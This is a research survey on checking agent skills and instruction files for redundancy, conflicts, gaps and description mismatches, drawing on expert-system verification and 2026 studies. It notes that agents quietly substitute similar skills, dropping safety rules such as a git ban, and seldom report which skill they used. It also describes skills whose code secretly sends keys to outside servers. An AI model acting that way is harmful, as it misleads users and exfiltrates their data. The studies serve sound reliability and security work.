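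Checking can take a lot of computation even when chains are short. For example, if a rule requires 20 intermediate conclusions, and each can follow from either of two inputs, there are only 41 rules and no chain is longer than two. But the label of the final conclusion has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 minimal environments, one for each way of choosing between the inputs. One could not predict this number from the rules' average breadth and depth.

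Williamson and Dahl report that KB-Reducer3, Boeing's version of KB-Reducer, analysed one knowledge base of 123 rules in just over five minutes but took roughly 120 hours for another with 156. The program stalled while computing labels for most of the knowledge bases they tried. They therefore let an analyst interrupt the labelling and check the rules processed so far, which were about two-thirds of the total in the difficult cases. The faults found this way were also faults in the full knowledge base, but the program could miss others.

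KB-Reducer3 also had to compare arithmetic conditions when it compared environments. For example, it had to determine whether "u is greater than 100" guarantees "u is greater than 50". No procedure can answer every such question in the language Boeing used, so the program relied on quick approximate tests and occasionally reported nonexistent faults or missed real ones.

### Searching less

Searching only part of the knowledge base reduces the computation needed. COVER let the user select one goal, then worked backwards from it through the relevant rules. But a rule that is redundant for that goal may be necessary for another. After a small change, KB-Reducer should need to recompute only the labels that the change affects.

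ESC, a 1987 checker based on decision tables, also divided the work. It grouped rules that set the same quantity, so developers did not have to sort the rules by context first. This made each table smaller, provided the rules were spread over many quantities.

COVER used two heuristics to find gaps. It combined only facts that the rules already connected, and it tried small combinations before large ones. Once it found a gap, it skipped any larger combination that contained it. On a rule base with 16 parameters of six values each, it generated about 168,000 combinations, which it called environments. A full table would have needed 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion.

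Another small example from Preece and colleagues shows what these savings can cost:

```
if enrolled and no bachelor's degree, then undergraduate
if not enrolled and bachelor's degree, then staff
if bachelor's degree and teaches, then professor
```

A full table has eight rows, three of them empty. Two of the empty rows describe people who are not enrolled and have no degree, and differ only in whether the person teaches. COVER combines these into a single report, "not enrolled and no degree", without losing accuracy. The third describes people who are enrolled, have a degree and do not teach, such as many graduate students. COVER reports this gap as "does not teach", which is too broad because the first two rules already cover many people who do not teach.

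Preece and colleagues acknowledge that such short reports may omit relevant conditions, but they preferred them to long lists of specific cases. The first heuristic has a more serious weakness, because COVER may not consider two facts together if the developers never connected them in their rules. It may then miss a gap that depends on both.

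## Which assumptions of the old methods hold for skills written in prose?

A checker such as COVER could analyse a rule base without running it because its developers took several things for granted about rules and inference engines. Preece and Shinghal set these assumptions out as five principles:

1. The definition of an anomaly depends on the language of the rules, both its grammar and the meaning of its expressions.
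2. An anomaly concerns the declarative meaning of the rules, which is what they state about the world, and not the way an engine carries them out.
3. A program detects anomalies in the syntax, or written form, even if people understand them by their meaning.
4. The checks cover only the knowledge base. They assume that the engine has certain properties and do not test it.
5. Anomalies are symptoms of probable errors and may turn out to be harmless.

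For skills written in prose, only the principle about symptoms holds unchanged. If each skill lists its precondition, action, result and exceptions separately, a program can compare entries much as it once compared rules. But this format does much less to make the engine reliable, because the engine is now a language model.

### A fixed form for the header only

The definition of a duplicate, C₁ = C₂ and d₁ = d₂, works because every rule has conditions and a conclusion. Only the header of a skill has a comparable structure. Agent Skills' official *Specification* requires a header of labelled fields followed by ordinary Markdown text. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that the header must contain a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. A program can check both limits, but it cannot easily check whether the description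 makes clear when to use the skill. Of 138,133 public skills, 98.1% had a description, but 52.3% gave no guidance on when to use the skill.

The body of a skill has no required parts. In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) sorted the sections of 238 skills from popular repositories by their content. Only 31.1% had a section on prerequisites, 21.9% on the output and 18.5% on handling errors. Three skills, or 1.3%, had a section on priority between conflicting instructions. Other skills may give this information under a different heading, but a program can't rely on finding it there.

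This also limits what a program can detect from syntax. Hong and colleagues collected 26 common faults from published advice on writing skills. A simple script could find five, such as an overlong name or a path with backslashes, and none of these occurred in more than three of the 238 skills. Finding the other 21 required understanding the text, so the researchers used a language model.

Separate fields would help only if authors also agreed on a vocabulary. ONCOCIN's checker could compare two rules because both used the same name for the same parameter. If one skill requires that "all tests have passed" and another produces "a green build", a program will not connect them unless someone has declared the two phrases equivalent. *Skill-Pro* (2026) divides each skill into an activation condition, a procedure and a termination condition, but leaves all three in natural language. A program can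 find the activation condition in such a skill but can't tell whether two activation conditions overlap.

Existing skills would also need converting. *From Skill Text to Skill Structure* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn skills into typed fields for purpose, inputs and outputs, phases, actions and resources. The fields made it easier to find the right skill in a collection of 6,184. But when people audited 100 conversions, they judged that the original text supported only 83%. A checker that reads the fields may therefore report a conflict that isn't in the original text, or miss one that the conversion removed.

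### Steps have an order

Reordering the steps of a skill can change its result, whereas reordering the conditions of a rule makes no difference. For example, if a skill says "publish, then run the tests" instead of "run the tests, then publish", a broken version can reach users before the tests catch it.

Preece and Shinghal knew that expert systems could mix facts about a domain with instructions for the engine. They advised developers to separate the two and, where possible, to check a conceptual model, which describes the domain independently of the program. Skills contain the same mixture. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) discusses a public skill for software that handles patient data. The skill forbids putting patient data in logs, a rule that applies at all times. It also requires checking, before an outside company receives any data, that the company has signed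 a data-protection agreement, which is a rule about the order of steps.

An author can restate much of this sequence as conditions. If sending data has the precondition "the company has signed the agreement", the requirement no longer depends on where it appears in the text. *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 70% of more than 5,000 public skills had at least one logical relation between instructions. The most common were limits on an action, preconditions, and postconditions, which must hold before the task counts as finished. Others were exceptions, fallbacks and instructions that override weaker ones. The fields for precondition, result and exceptions can hold most of these, though the steps within a single action still need an order.

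### A language model as the inference engine

Preece and Shinghal considered it a strength that developers could verify the knowledge base and the engine independently. But they added that developers must state which properties of the engine the checks rely on, and test the engine for them. Apart from special arrangements such as ONCOCIN's default rules, the old checks relied on four:

- A rule applies when its conditions hold, and only then.
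- Unrelated rules make no difference.
- A rule that applies takes full effect.
- The same facts give the same result every time.

A language model guarantees none of them.

Whether an agent opens a skill depends on the model and on its harness, the program that supplies the model with context and tools. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, gave eight models 177 tasks, each calling for one of 79 real skills. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened the right skill in 97% of runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 32%. With Codex as the harness and the same skills, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share rose to 65%. Models also opened skills they did not need. On 53 tasks that shared a topic with a skill but did not need it, the models that were best at using skills tended to make this mistake more often.

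Adding unrelated skills to a library can make agents load far fewer of the relevant ones. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, kept 82 tasks and their relevant skills fixed while adding random skills to the library. Three open-weight models loaded 73.6% of the relevant skills with no additions and 27.4% with 1,000 additions. In about half the runs with 1,000 additions, they loaded no skill at all. The models could still recognise the relevant skills, picking 73.9% of them when they only had to choose from the same list without doing the task.

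The descriptions of the unrelated skills seem to be the main reason agents fail to load the relevant ones. On ten of the tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the names, descriptions and locations of the 1,000 added skills with placeholders of about the same length. The share of relevant skills loaded rose from 18.6% to 63.9%.

These results undermine the general definition of redundancy, which counts a rule as redundant if removing it changes nothing. A rule that never applies in an expert system meets that definition. But a skill that never applies in a large library still affects which other skills the model loads, so it doesn't count as redundant even though removing it would help.

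A model may also carry out only part of a skill. Han and colleagues scored how fully models followed a skill's required steps after opening it. A perfect score was 1, and no model averaged more than 0.64. Scores were higher for skills that prescribe a particular tool or file format than for open-ended planning, which suggests that precise instructions are easier to follow. When a model followed a skill poorly, it completed less of the task than it did without any skills. A model can also apply a skill too literally. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) reports that agents misapplied or ignored guidance in 10.0% of runs with skills, including cases in which the agent missed a condition.

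Clearer wording removes some of these failures. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a skill for processing clinical notes required the agent to delete the files afterwards, but the agent left them on disk. Across 86 tests of this kind, agents broke the skill's logic in 35% to 70% of cases, depending on the model and harness. These are not typical failure rates, because the researchers had selected relations whose violation would be serious. In 12 cases they examined more closely, human readers could always work out the safe action from the original text. When the researchers rewrote the skills to make conditions and priorities more prominent, without changing the policy, violations fell from 11 cases to 5. An agent may therefore still fail to follow a text that is clear to people.

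*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) similarly recommends that skill authors state which tasks a skill supports, when it does not apply, what environment it needs and what output to expect.

### One instruction in 1,650 sessions

McMillan tested whether the layout of an instruction file affects how reliably an agent follows it. The file told Claude Code to begin every new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. A program could detect the comment, and the instruction was too simple to misunderstand. Without the instruction, the agent never wrote the comment.

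The study varied the length of the file, the position of the instruction, the number of instruction files and the presence of a contradictory instruction. Each combination tested had 50 sessions, divided equally among five programming tasks in the main project. Most sessions used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave these results:

| Feature | Versions tested | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
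| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the instruction | lines 2, 63, 128, 187 and 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two files in subdirectories | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradiction in AGENTS.md | absent; present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. The evidence on position and the number of files is weaker, and effects of less than about six percentage points remain possible.

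The task mattered much more. The agent added the comment to 84.4% of functions when it built a button but only 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Adherence also tended to decline within a session, with each additional function lowering the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. Starting from a compliance rate of 67.7%, that would mean 66.4% for the next function and about 54% after ten. But the decline was not steady, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall downward trend. McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not set out to test for it, so the finding needs replication.

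In sessions where the agent omitted the comment at least once, it typically first did so at the fourth function, but it still added the comment to 55% of the functions after that, so an omission did not mean that it had lost the instruction. An expert system would not apply a rule to one function and skip it for the next if both met the same conditions.

Claude Code also has no setting that makes the model repeat its random choices, so two runs of the same task can differ. A few correct runs therefore don't rule out a fault. If an agent skips a step in a third of its runs, three runs in a row will all look correct about 30% of the time.

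The exact percentages apply only to this comment and these conditions. The study used two TypeScript projects and single-prompt sessions, and the results differed between models. With the same file, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 54.9% of the time, compared with 67.7% for Sonnet 4.6.

### Moving the order into a program

A more thorough remedy is to have a program control the order of the steps instead of the model. SIGIL, a system by Dantanarayana and colleagues, uses a language model once to turn a skill into a program. The program runs the steps in order and calls a model only for judgements, such as whether a text contains patient data. The researchers tested 11 skills with strict procedures on four models, including Claude Opus 5. When the models read the original skills, they met between 26.2% and 54.0% of the requirements on average. With programs compiled by Opus 5, all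 four models met 100%.

Compiling a skill into a program restores much of the old assumption about the engine, because the program can't skip a step or run two in the wrong order. But the model may still fail to recognise patient data. If the compiling model misreads the skill, the program will repeat the mistake on every run. SIGIL checks the structure of its translation, but Dantanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that reading the original correctly still depends on judgement.

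### Symptoms with less predictable effects

The distinction between anomalies and errors applies to skills as much as to rules. A team may keep a general skill for reviewing code and a narrower one for reviewing database changes, just as expert-system developers kept a general rule behind a specific one. A skill that has the agent fix faults and retest until the tests pass contains a deliberate loop.

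But the effect of an anomaly is harder to predict in a skill library than in a rule base. Once ONCOCIN's developers knew the order in which its engine tried rules, they could work out whether two conflicting rules would ever affect a dose. In McMillan's study, one instruction required a comment in every function, and a contradictory one in AGENTS.md banned such comments inside functions, so every function broke one of the two. The contradiction did not measurably change how often the agent added the comment, so testing only the instruction to add it would not have revealed the conflict.

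### Five skills for one project

Suppose a team that runs a website has these five invented skills:

```
run-tests: Use after the code changes.
  Run every automated test and list the failures.

check-build: Use when someone has edited the program.
  Execute the whole suite. Report whatever breaks.

publish-release: Use when a change is ready to go live.
  Get the changelog from write-changelog. Run all the tests.
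  If they pass, publish the change and give it a version number.

write-changelog: Use when a release needs a list of changes.
  Put the version number from publish-release at the top.
  List the changes below it.

urgent-fix: Use when the site is down and a fix is ready to go live.
  Publish at once. Run all the tests afterwards.
```

The same skills in a more regular form, with one agreed phrase for each condition, look like this. None of them states an exception.

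| Skill | Precondition | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| run-tests | code changed | run all tests | failures listed |
| check-build | code changed | run all tests | failures listed |
| publish-release | change ready, changelog written | run all tests, then publish | change live, version numbered |
| write-changelog | version numbered | list the changes | changelog written |
| urgent-fix | change ready, site down | publish, then run all tests | change live |

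The skills `run-tests` and `check-build` are redundant because they do the same job. Comparing their wording would miss this because they share almost no words. A program that scores similarity of meaning might notice the pair, but it might also flag two skills that run different tests. In the structured form, the two rows are identical. A run of the agent would probably look normal, since either skill does the job.

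`publish-release` and `write-changelog` form a cycle. `publish-release` needs a changelog, and `write-changelog` needs a version number that only `publish-release` supplies. A text search would find that each skill mentions the other, but it would find the same for two skills that merely recommend each other. The structured form shows that each needs the other's result. An expert system would never get past this loop. An agent might look up the last version number, add one and continue, so the run could succeed and the fault go unnoticed.

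**Conflict.** When the site is down and a fix is ready, `publish-release` requires tests before publication and `urgent-fix` requires them afterwards. Comparing the words shows only that both skills mention tests and publishing. A structured comparison finds the conflict if someone has declared the two orders incompatible and, as with KB-Reducer, has first removed the loop. Under a strict reading, the loop prevents `publish-release` from ever starting, so it can't conflict with anything. The team could resolve the conflict by making an outage an exception to `publish-release`.

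**Gap.** No skill covers an outage for which there is no fix yet, when the team might want to restore the previous version. Comparing the texts cannot reveal a missing skill. A table in the style of ONCOCIN's checker can, once the loop is gone:

| Site | Change ready | Skills for going live |
|---|---|---|
| up | yes | `publish-release` |
| up | no | none |
| down | yes | `publish-release` and `urgent-fix` |
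| down | no | none |

The table has two empty rows, and the team has to decide that the row where the site works and there is nothing to publish needs no skill. If nobody had listed "site down" as a condition, probably only a run during an outage would expose the gap, and even then the agent might improvise well enough that nobody noticed.

A structured comparison can therefore find all four faults, but it cannot predict which skill the agent will load when the site is down and a fix is ready. Finding that out requires running the agent repeatedly with the rest of the library installed.

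## What happens when two skills overlap or conflict?

If two installed skills do the same job, an agent may open one and never read the other. A requirement that appears only in the unread skill then has no effect, even if it is a safety rule.

Yan and colleagues describe a project with a skill called `checkpoint`, which forbids any change to the state of git, the program that records versions of the project's files. With only this skill installed, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved a handoff note and left git alone. The researchers then added a similar skill with the same name, in a folder called `checkpoint-2`. Given the same request, the model opened the second skill and committed the work, recording the changes in git. The model did not say in its reply which skill it had used. Both runs completed the task, so a test that checked only for completion would have passed both.

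### How often skills overlap

To find out how common such pairs are, Yan and colleagues started with 20,947 public code repositories containing skills. They used the full list of files in each to work out which skills Claude Code would load there, leaving out examples, documentation and folders meant for other agents. GPT-6 Astra, a language model, separated the repositories people worked in from collections that only offered skills for others to copy. This produced 5,106 lists, each showing the skills available in one project or one developer's personal settings.

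They then looked for pairs of skills that did the same job. They counted near-identical texts as versions of one skill, so these could not form a pair. For each remaining skill, a program found the ten others with the most similar names and descriptions, first within the same list and then among skills by other authors. GPT-6 Astra judged a sample of 3,754 pairs and confirmed that 1,639 did the same job.

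From this sample, the researchers estimate that 23.5% of installed skills share a list with another skill that does the same job. The share was 37% in projects that had copied an entire public collection and 19% in other projects. For 63.7% of installed skills, another author has published a skill that does the same job, so a user could create a new overlap by installing it.

The estimates are probably low, because GPT-6 Astra was given only the most similar candidate for each skill and public repositories rarely include a developer's personal skills and plugins. The estimates also depend on how the model judged whether two skills do "the same job". On 100 pairs, its agreement with the joint verdict of two human raters was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. By the usual standard, that supports only tentative conclusions.

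### What a second skill changes

Two skills for the same job can both complete a task in different ways, so Yan and colleagues listed each skill's core functions. A core function is a requirement that a capable model would usually not meet without the skill. It must also appear word for word in the skill, and someone must be able to check it in the agent's files, commands or reply. The ban on changing git is one example.

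GPT-6 Astra listed each skill's core functions before any test runs, looking at one skill at a time, and found an average of 8.4 per skill. It ranked strongly worded requirements first, such as those with "must" or "never". A run's fidelity is the share of the first three applicable core functions that it fulfils. In the pairs tested, 73% of the applicable core functions were exclusive, meaning that the other skill in the pair did not require the same thing.

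The experiment covered 312 pairs. For each pair, the researchers prepared a small project and a request that described the job without naming either skill. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 carried out the request with the installed skill alone, with the similar skill alone, with both, and with the installed skill and an unrelated one. The table shows which skills they used:

| Skills available | Used the installed skill | Used only the other skill | Used neither |
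|---|---|---|---|
| Installed skill alone | 70% | – | 30% |
| Installed skill and an unrelated one | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| Installed skill and a similar one | 50% | 12% | 38% |

Use of the installed skill fell by 19.9 percentage points when a similar skill was present and by 5.9 points when an unrelated one was. In both cases, the models more often used no skill. In 12% of runs with the similar skill, they used it instead of the installed one, but they almost never did this with the unrelated skill.

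Task completion was 1.9 points higher with both skills than with the installed skill alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Fidelity fell by 2.6 points. The models were as likely as before to fulfil core functions specified in both skills, but fidelity on those specified in only one fell by 5.6 points.

These averages look small partly because the skills had limited influence. The models fulfilled 57.3% of the first three core functions with the installed skill alone and 46.3% with only the similar skill, so even completely replacing the installed skill would have lowered that rate by only 11 points. An average also gives a broken safety rule the same weight as a wrongly formatted heading.

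A similar skill can make core functions disappear through substitution or interference. In substitution, the agent uses the similar skill instead of the installed one. In interference, the agent uses the installed skill, but the similar one still changes the result, for example because the agent follows instructions from both. Runs that used neither skill accounted for 45% of the lost fidelity, substitution for 36%, and runs that used the installed skill for about 20%.

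Users would rarely have learned of a substitution from the agent. In the 113 runs where the similar skill replaced the installed one, the agent named the skill in its final reply only once (0.9%) and never mentioned there that another suitable skill existed.

The effect also appears in Codex, where a similar skill lowered use of the installed one by 18.2 points across 193 pairs and three OpenAI models. The drop for the same pairs in Claude Code was 20.1 points.

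### Duplicate rules and duplicate skills

In ONCOCIN, two duplicate rules gave a patient the same dose, so they did no harm until someone revised only one of them. Two skills for the same job usually differ already. Removing either one can change the result, so they are not redundant by the old definition.

A safety rule in one skill can be lost even when no other skill contradicts it. If one skill forbids commits and another requires them, a checker can report the contradiction. If the second skill doesn't mention git, the two texts are compatible, but an agent that opens only the second may still commit the work. The prohibition applies only once the agent has read the skill that contains it, whereas a data-driven expert system would apply a rule against commits whenever its conditions held, even if no other rule mentioned commits.

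A team can reduce this risk by moving the prohibition into an instruction file, which loads in every session. However, McMillan's results suggest that the agent may still not always follow it.

An agent that reads both skills recovers the missing rule but then has to reconcile two sets of instructions. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that merges such skills in advance, distinguishes hard conflicts from soft ones. In a hard conflict, the skills require incompatible actions at the same point in a task, while in a soft conflict they express competing preferences, such as concise code and extensive comments.

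Some apparent conflicts disappear once it is clear when each instruction applies. In one example, a spreadsheet skill recommends an add-on library for editing, while another skill allows only Python's standard library for auditing. An agent can follow both if it treats editing and auditing as separate phases.

### Larger libraries

A single unrelated skill had a small effect, but a library may contain hundreds. In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) measured the effect of adding such a library to skills known to help. They used SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies skills with each task, and kept only tasks on which every supplied skill raised the pass rate by at least four percentage points. This left 21 tasks for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17 for Sonnet 4.6.

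The models first worked with only the helpful skills, then with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills that included them. Compared with the helpful skills alone, the pass rate was 8, 14 and 21 points lower. The table compares the smallest and largest libraries:

| Skills the agent opened | Share of runs, helpful skills only | Share of runs, 202 skills | Pass rate, helpful skills only | Pass rate, 202 skills |
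|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only helpful ones | 88.0% | 52.6% | 52% | 45% |
| At least one other | 0% | 8.9% | – | about 9% |
| None | 12.0% | 38.5% | 12% | 7% |

The overall pass rate is the sum of each share multiplied by its pass rate. With the helpful skills alone, it is 0.88 × 52% + 0.12 × 12%, or about 47%. With 202 skills it is about 27%. (Rounding makes the difference 20 points instead of 21.)

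If the agent had kept choosing skills as before and only the pass rates had changed, the result would have been 0.88 × 45% + 0.12 × 7%, or about 40%. About 7 points of the loss come from poorer work after the same choice, which Song and Wei call context overhead. The other 14 come from changes in which skills, if any, the agent opened, which they call skill shadowing. The estimate for context overhead is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −13 to 25 points, so the true effect could be zero. The interval for skill shadowing is 6 to 26 points.

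A wrong skill can hide the right one, as the term "shadowing" implies. On a task called `mario-coin-counting`, the agent opened `video-frame-extraction`, which was not among the helpful skills, in all 26 runs. But most of the change came from runs in which the agent opened no skill. With the largest library, Haiku opened no skill in 65.9% of its runs, and its pass rate fell by 26 points. Sonnet opened no skill in only 4.5% of its runs but opened at least one wrong skill in 14.0%, and its pass rate fell by 15 points.

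*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, calls the experiment behind the 21-point figure a conditional case study because it includes only tasks on which every supplied skill had already helped. The figure therefore does not show how much a typical library lowers performance.

Irrelevant skills reduce success less when a model can manage without skills. When Liu and colleagues added 1,000 irrelevant skills, the share of tasks solved within three attempts fell from 51.6% to 38.6%. On a smaller set of 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%, although the share of relevant skills it loaded fell from 81.3% to 30.9%.

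When a language model narrowed the library to at most five skills for each task in a separate first step, the success rate with 1,000 additions returned to 51.6%, and token use fell by nearly three quarters. However, this step sometimes leaves out a skill the agent will need later.

Studies differ on how large a library must be before selection suffers. Han and colleagues found most of the decline between one skill and ten, with little further change up to 30. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports a steep fall beyond a threshold. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* reproduces figures from that work showing selection accuracy of 96–98% with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. According to the survey, where the drop occurs depends on factors including how the system retrieves skills, how long their descriptions are and how much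 they overlap.

A larger library can also improve results. In *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026), performance rose with library size in every domain and levelled off near 200 skills. The gain from the first 200 ranged from 3.1 points for the audio program Reaper to 14.2 points for Excel. Those agents started with no skills, so the added skills supplied procedures they lacked. The agents in Song and Wei's experiment already had the skills they needed, and the added skills mostly made the right ones harder to select.

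### The place of installation

When two skills share a name, the agent's software may choose between them before the model sees either. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, a skill installed by the organisation overrides a developer's personal skill, which overrides a project skill. A plugin's skill gets a prefix, so it remains available alongside the others. If a skill in a subfolder shares a name with one at the root of the project, Claude Code keeps both and tells the model to use the one whose folder contains the files it is working on.

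Other agents follow different rules. According to Google's *Managing Agent Skills*, its coding agent, Gemini CLI, gives project skills precedence over personal ones. Yan and colleagues report that GitHub's Copilot CLI does the same, while Codex lists both skills. The same skill folders can therefore produce different behaviour in different agents.

Yan and colleagues' experiment included 81 pairs of skills with the same name. When the similar skill was in the personal folder, the project skill disappeared from the model's list in all 243 runs, and its use was 35.0 points lower than when it was present alone. The models still read the hidden skill's files directly from the project folder in 29.2% of runs, so the override did not reliably enforce either version.

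A second skill had much less effect when it came from a plugin. The models used the plugin's version in only 2.9% of runs, and use of the project skill fell by 6.2 points, compared with 16.9 points when both skills of the same pairs were in the project.

Reversing the order of the list changed use of the installed skill by only 0.6 points, which is well within chance variation. A personal override has a larger effect because it removes an option. The plugin result is harder to explain because the model still receives both skills. The prefix may make the plugin's version look like a poorer match for the request.

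An override can also cause trouble outside experiments. Yan and colleagues cite a developer who asked for a project's `self-improvement` skill. A personal copy with the same name ran instead and targeted an unrelated repository, which the developer discovered only by reading the output. Gemini CLI must ask the user's permission each time it activates a skill, so the user may notice such a mistake before the skill runs.

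### A guard at the first read

Yan and colleagues found that the first skill an agent reads largely determines which core functions it fulfils. They reversed the list of skills by adding one character to a folder name, and in 79 combinations of a skill pair and a model, the agent then opened a different skill first. Runs that opened the similar skill first fulfilled 9.4 points fewer of the core functions exclusive to the installed skill. The difference was 22.1 points for Haiku 4.5 and zero for Opus 5, which often read both skills.

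In 97% of the runs where the agent opened the similar skill first, it had not yet changed any files, so there was still time to intervene. The researchers used a hook, a small program that runs before each tool call and can block it. If the agent tried to read the similar skill before the installed one, the hook blocked the call and returned a message telling the agent to use the installed skill. The message did not mention any of the core functions.

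They ran 187 combinations in which the model had previously opened the similar skill first, each with and without the hook. After a refusal, the model switched to the installed skill in 96% of 179 cases. Fidelity on the exclusive core functions rose by 9.1 points across all these runs, and by 17.8 points where the model chose the similar skill first in both runs. Redirected runs fulfilled as many of these functions as runs in which the model had opened the installed skill by itself, and task completion did not change significantly.

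The hook works only if someone has decided which skill should take priority. The researchers treated the installed skill as the one the user wanted, but a developer may have added a personal version because the project's version was unsuitable. Yan and colleagues suggest that a platform could store this decision once for each pair of skills, as a lockfile records which version of a software package a project uses.

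### Checking at installation

When a user installs a skill, a program can easily detect some overlaps by comparing folder names to find overrides and texts to find near-copies. It can also check whether the list of skills is too long. Claude Code limits the list to 1% of the model's context window, which Yan and colleagues measured as 6,000 characters for Opus 5. In their tests of two similar skills, this limit would have removed at least one of the two descriptions from 95.8% of Opus 5's lists. They raised the limit to 20,000 characters for the experiment, so models in ordinary use may have less information when choosing a skill than the tested models had.

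Similar descriptions are weak evidence that two skills do the same job, so finding duplicates requires reading the skills' bodies. When the researchers grouped pairs from different projects by similarity score, only 10% to 37% of the pairs in each group scoring below 0.9 did the same job. A language model can compare the full texts and list the core functions that only one skill has. A user could then learn, before installing `checkpoint-2`, that it lacks the other skill's ban on changing git. Anthropic's audit command, which looks for outdated or conflicting instructions, might not report such an omission.

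The comparison also has to run on each developer's machine. A check of the project's repository can't detect a personal skill that overrides a project skill, or a plugin that only one team member has installed.

A check at installation cannot determine which skill the agent will open, because that depends partly on a request nobody has made yet. The request also determines which core functions apply. For example, a ban on commits makes no difference when someone only asks for a summary of the notes. Even a known request may not determine which skill the agent opens, as the 79 combinations with different first reads show.

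A check could still give the guard the list of overlapping skills it needs, along with the user's decision about each pair. The guard would then protect the chosen skill whenever the agent tried to open the other one. It would make no difference in runs where the agent opened neither skill, which made up 38% of runs with two similar skills installed.

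## How well do static checkers judge a single skill or instruction file?

A single skill can also be inconsistent with itself, for example when its description mentions a feature that its scripts don't have. Knowledge engineers checked for such mismatches by comparing descriptions of one system at different levels, which Preece calls cross-reference verification. An expert-system project might have a conceptual model of the domain, a design model and the finished program, and every concept in the conceptual model should have a counterpart in the design model and the program. Preece knew of no data on how well this worked.

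The description in a skill's header, the instructions in its body and the scripts in its folder can each change without the others. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a public skill for drawing charts with the software library D3. The skill's documentation names version 6 of the library in one place and version 7.9.0 in another. It also requires sorting the data first, but a sample script leaves them unsorted, so the order of elements in the chart may depend on the input order.

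### What counts as a mismatch

A skill's description is shorter than its code, so it always leaves something out. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts an omission as a fault only if the omitted behaviour affects security and goes beyond what the description covers. If a description says "read local files and produce a summary report", the code can save the report in a particular folder without fault. It is a fault if the description mentions only reading and analysing files but the code also reads a secret key and sends it to an outside server.

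A manual review of 4,556 skills with scripts found this kind of fault in 9.4%. In another 24.3%, the description was only less detailed than the code. The study's checker, SkillScope, flagged 487 skills, 413 of them correctly, and missed 15 faulty ones.

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) reports deviations in 80.0% of 49,943 skills. Much of the gap between 9.4% and 80.0% probably comes from differing definitions. He and colleagues treat the whole SKILL.md file as the description, while Wu and colleagues compare only the metadata, such as the header, with the instructions and code. If a skill mentions internet access in its body but not in its header, only Wu and colleagues count a deviation. They also count permissions that a skill declares but never uses. Their figure is an automatic estimate, and their classifier attributed about four-fifths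 of the deviations it labelled to oversight rather than malice.

### How SkillConsist compares the two sides

*SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for any mismatch between a skill's declared and implemented behaviour, whether or not it affects security. This is difficult partly because a SKILL.md file mixes the two. The instruction "run the synchronization script and upload its result" is part of the implementation, because the agent will carry it out, while a sample command in the same file may only declare that an option exists. It is also difficult because one sentence of a description may correspond to several steps in the code.

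Suppose a skill's documentation says that its `export` command produces JSON files by default, but the script's default is CSV, another file format. SkillConsist would process the skill as follows:

1. **Records.** A language model turns each statement about behaviour into a record with a condition, an object, an effect and a source location, and labels it as declared, implemented or both. Program analysis adds further records from the code. Here, the declared record gives JSON as the default format for `export`, and the implemented one gives CSV.
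2. **Graphs.** The program builds one graph for each side. It links two records if, for example, the result of one is an input or a condition of the other.
3. **Alignment.** For each group of linked records, the program searches the other graph for a counterpart that concerns the same object and command. It adds linked records until they cover every condition, input and result. It searches in both directions, because a search that started only from the documentation would miss undocumented behaviour.
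4. **Differencing.** The program compares the matched groups field by field and reports a conflict between JSON and CSV. If it could not establish that the script really uses its default, it would leave the question open.
5. **Missing counterparts.** Behaviour with no counterpart is either unimplemented or undeclared. The program reports it only after checking every place where the counterpart could be.

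Following links between records serves the same purpose as following chains of rules in COVER. When Meng and colleagues restricted the implementation side to single records, SkillConsist located 29% of known faults, down from 58%.

SkillConsist was tested on the 500 most downloaded skills from the public registry ClawHub and 133 from a collection built to study attacks. Human reviewers found at least one inconsistency in 319 of these 633 skills. SkillConsist flagged 327 skills, of which 284 were inconsistent (86.85% precision). It missed 35 of the 319 inconsistent skills (89.03% recall).

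SkillConsist did less well at identifying specific faults, which a developer needs in order to fix a skill. Of the 858 faults it reported, 580 were genuine (67.60%). These covered 257 of the 442 faults that the reviewers had marked (58.14%). For most of the faults it missed, the program had retrieved the necessary passages but failed to match them correctly. This is the vocabulary problem again, because a skill may refer to the same file or setting in several ways.

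Asking a language model directly to find the inconsistencies worked much worse. Meng and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the model that SkillConsist uses, the full text of each skill. On the 500 public skills, only 12% of the specific faults reported this way were genuine. Across the whole benchmark, the best of four alternative methods scored 67.5% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 67.0% for flagging every skill.

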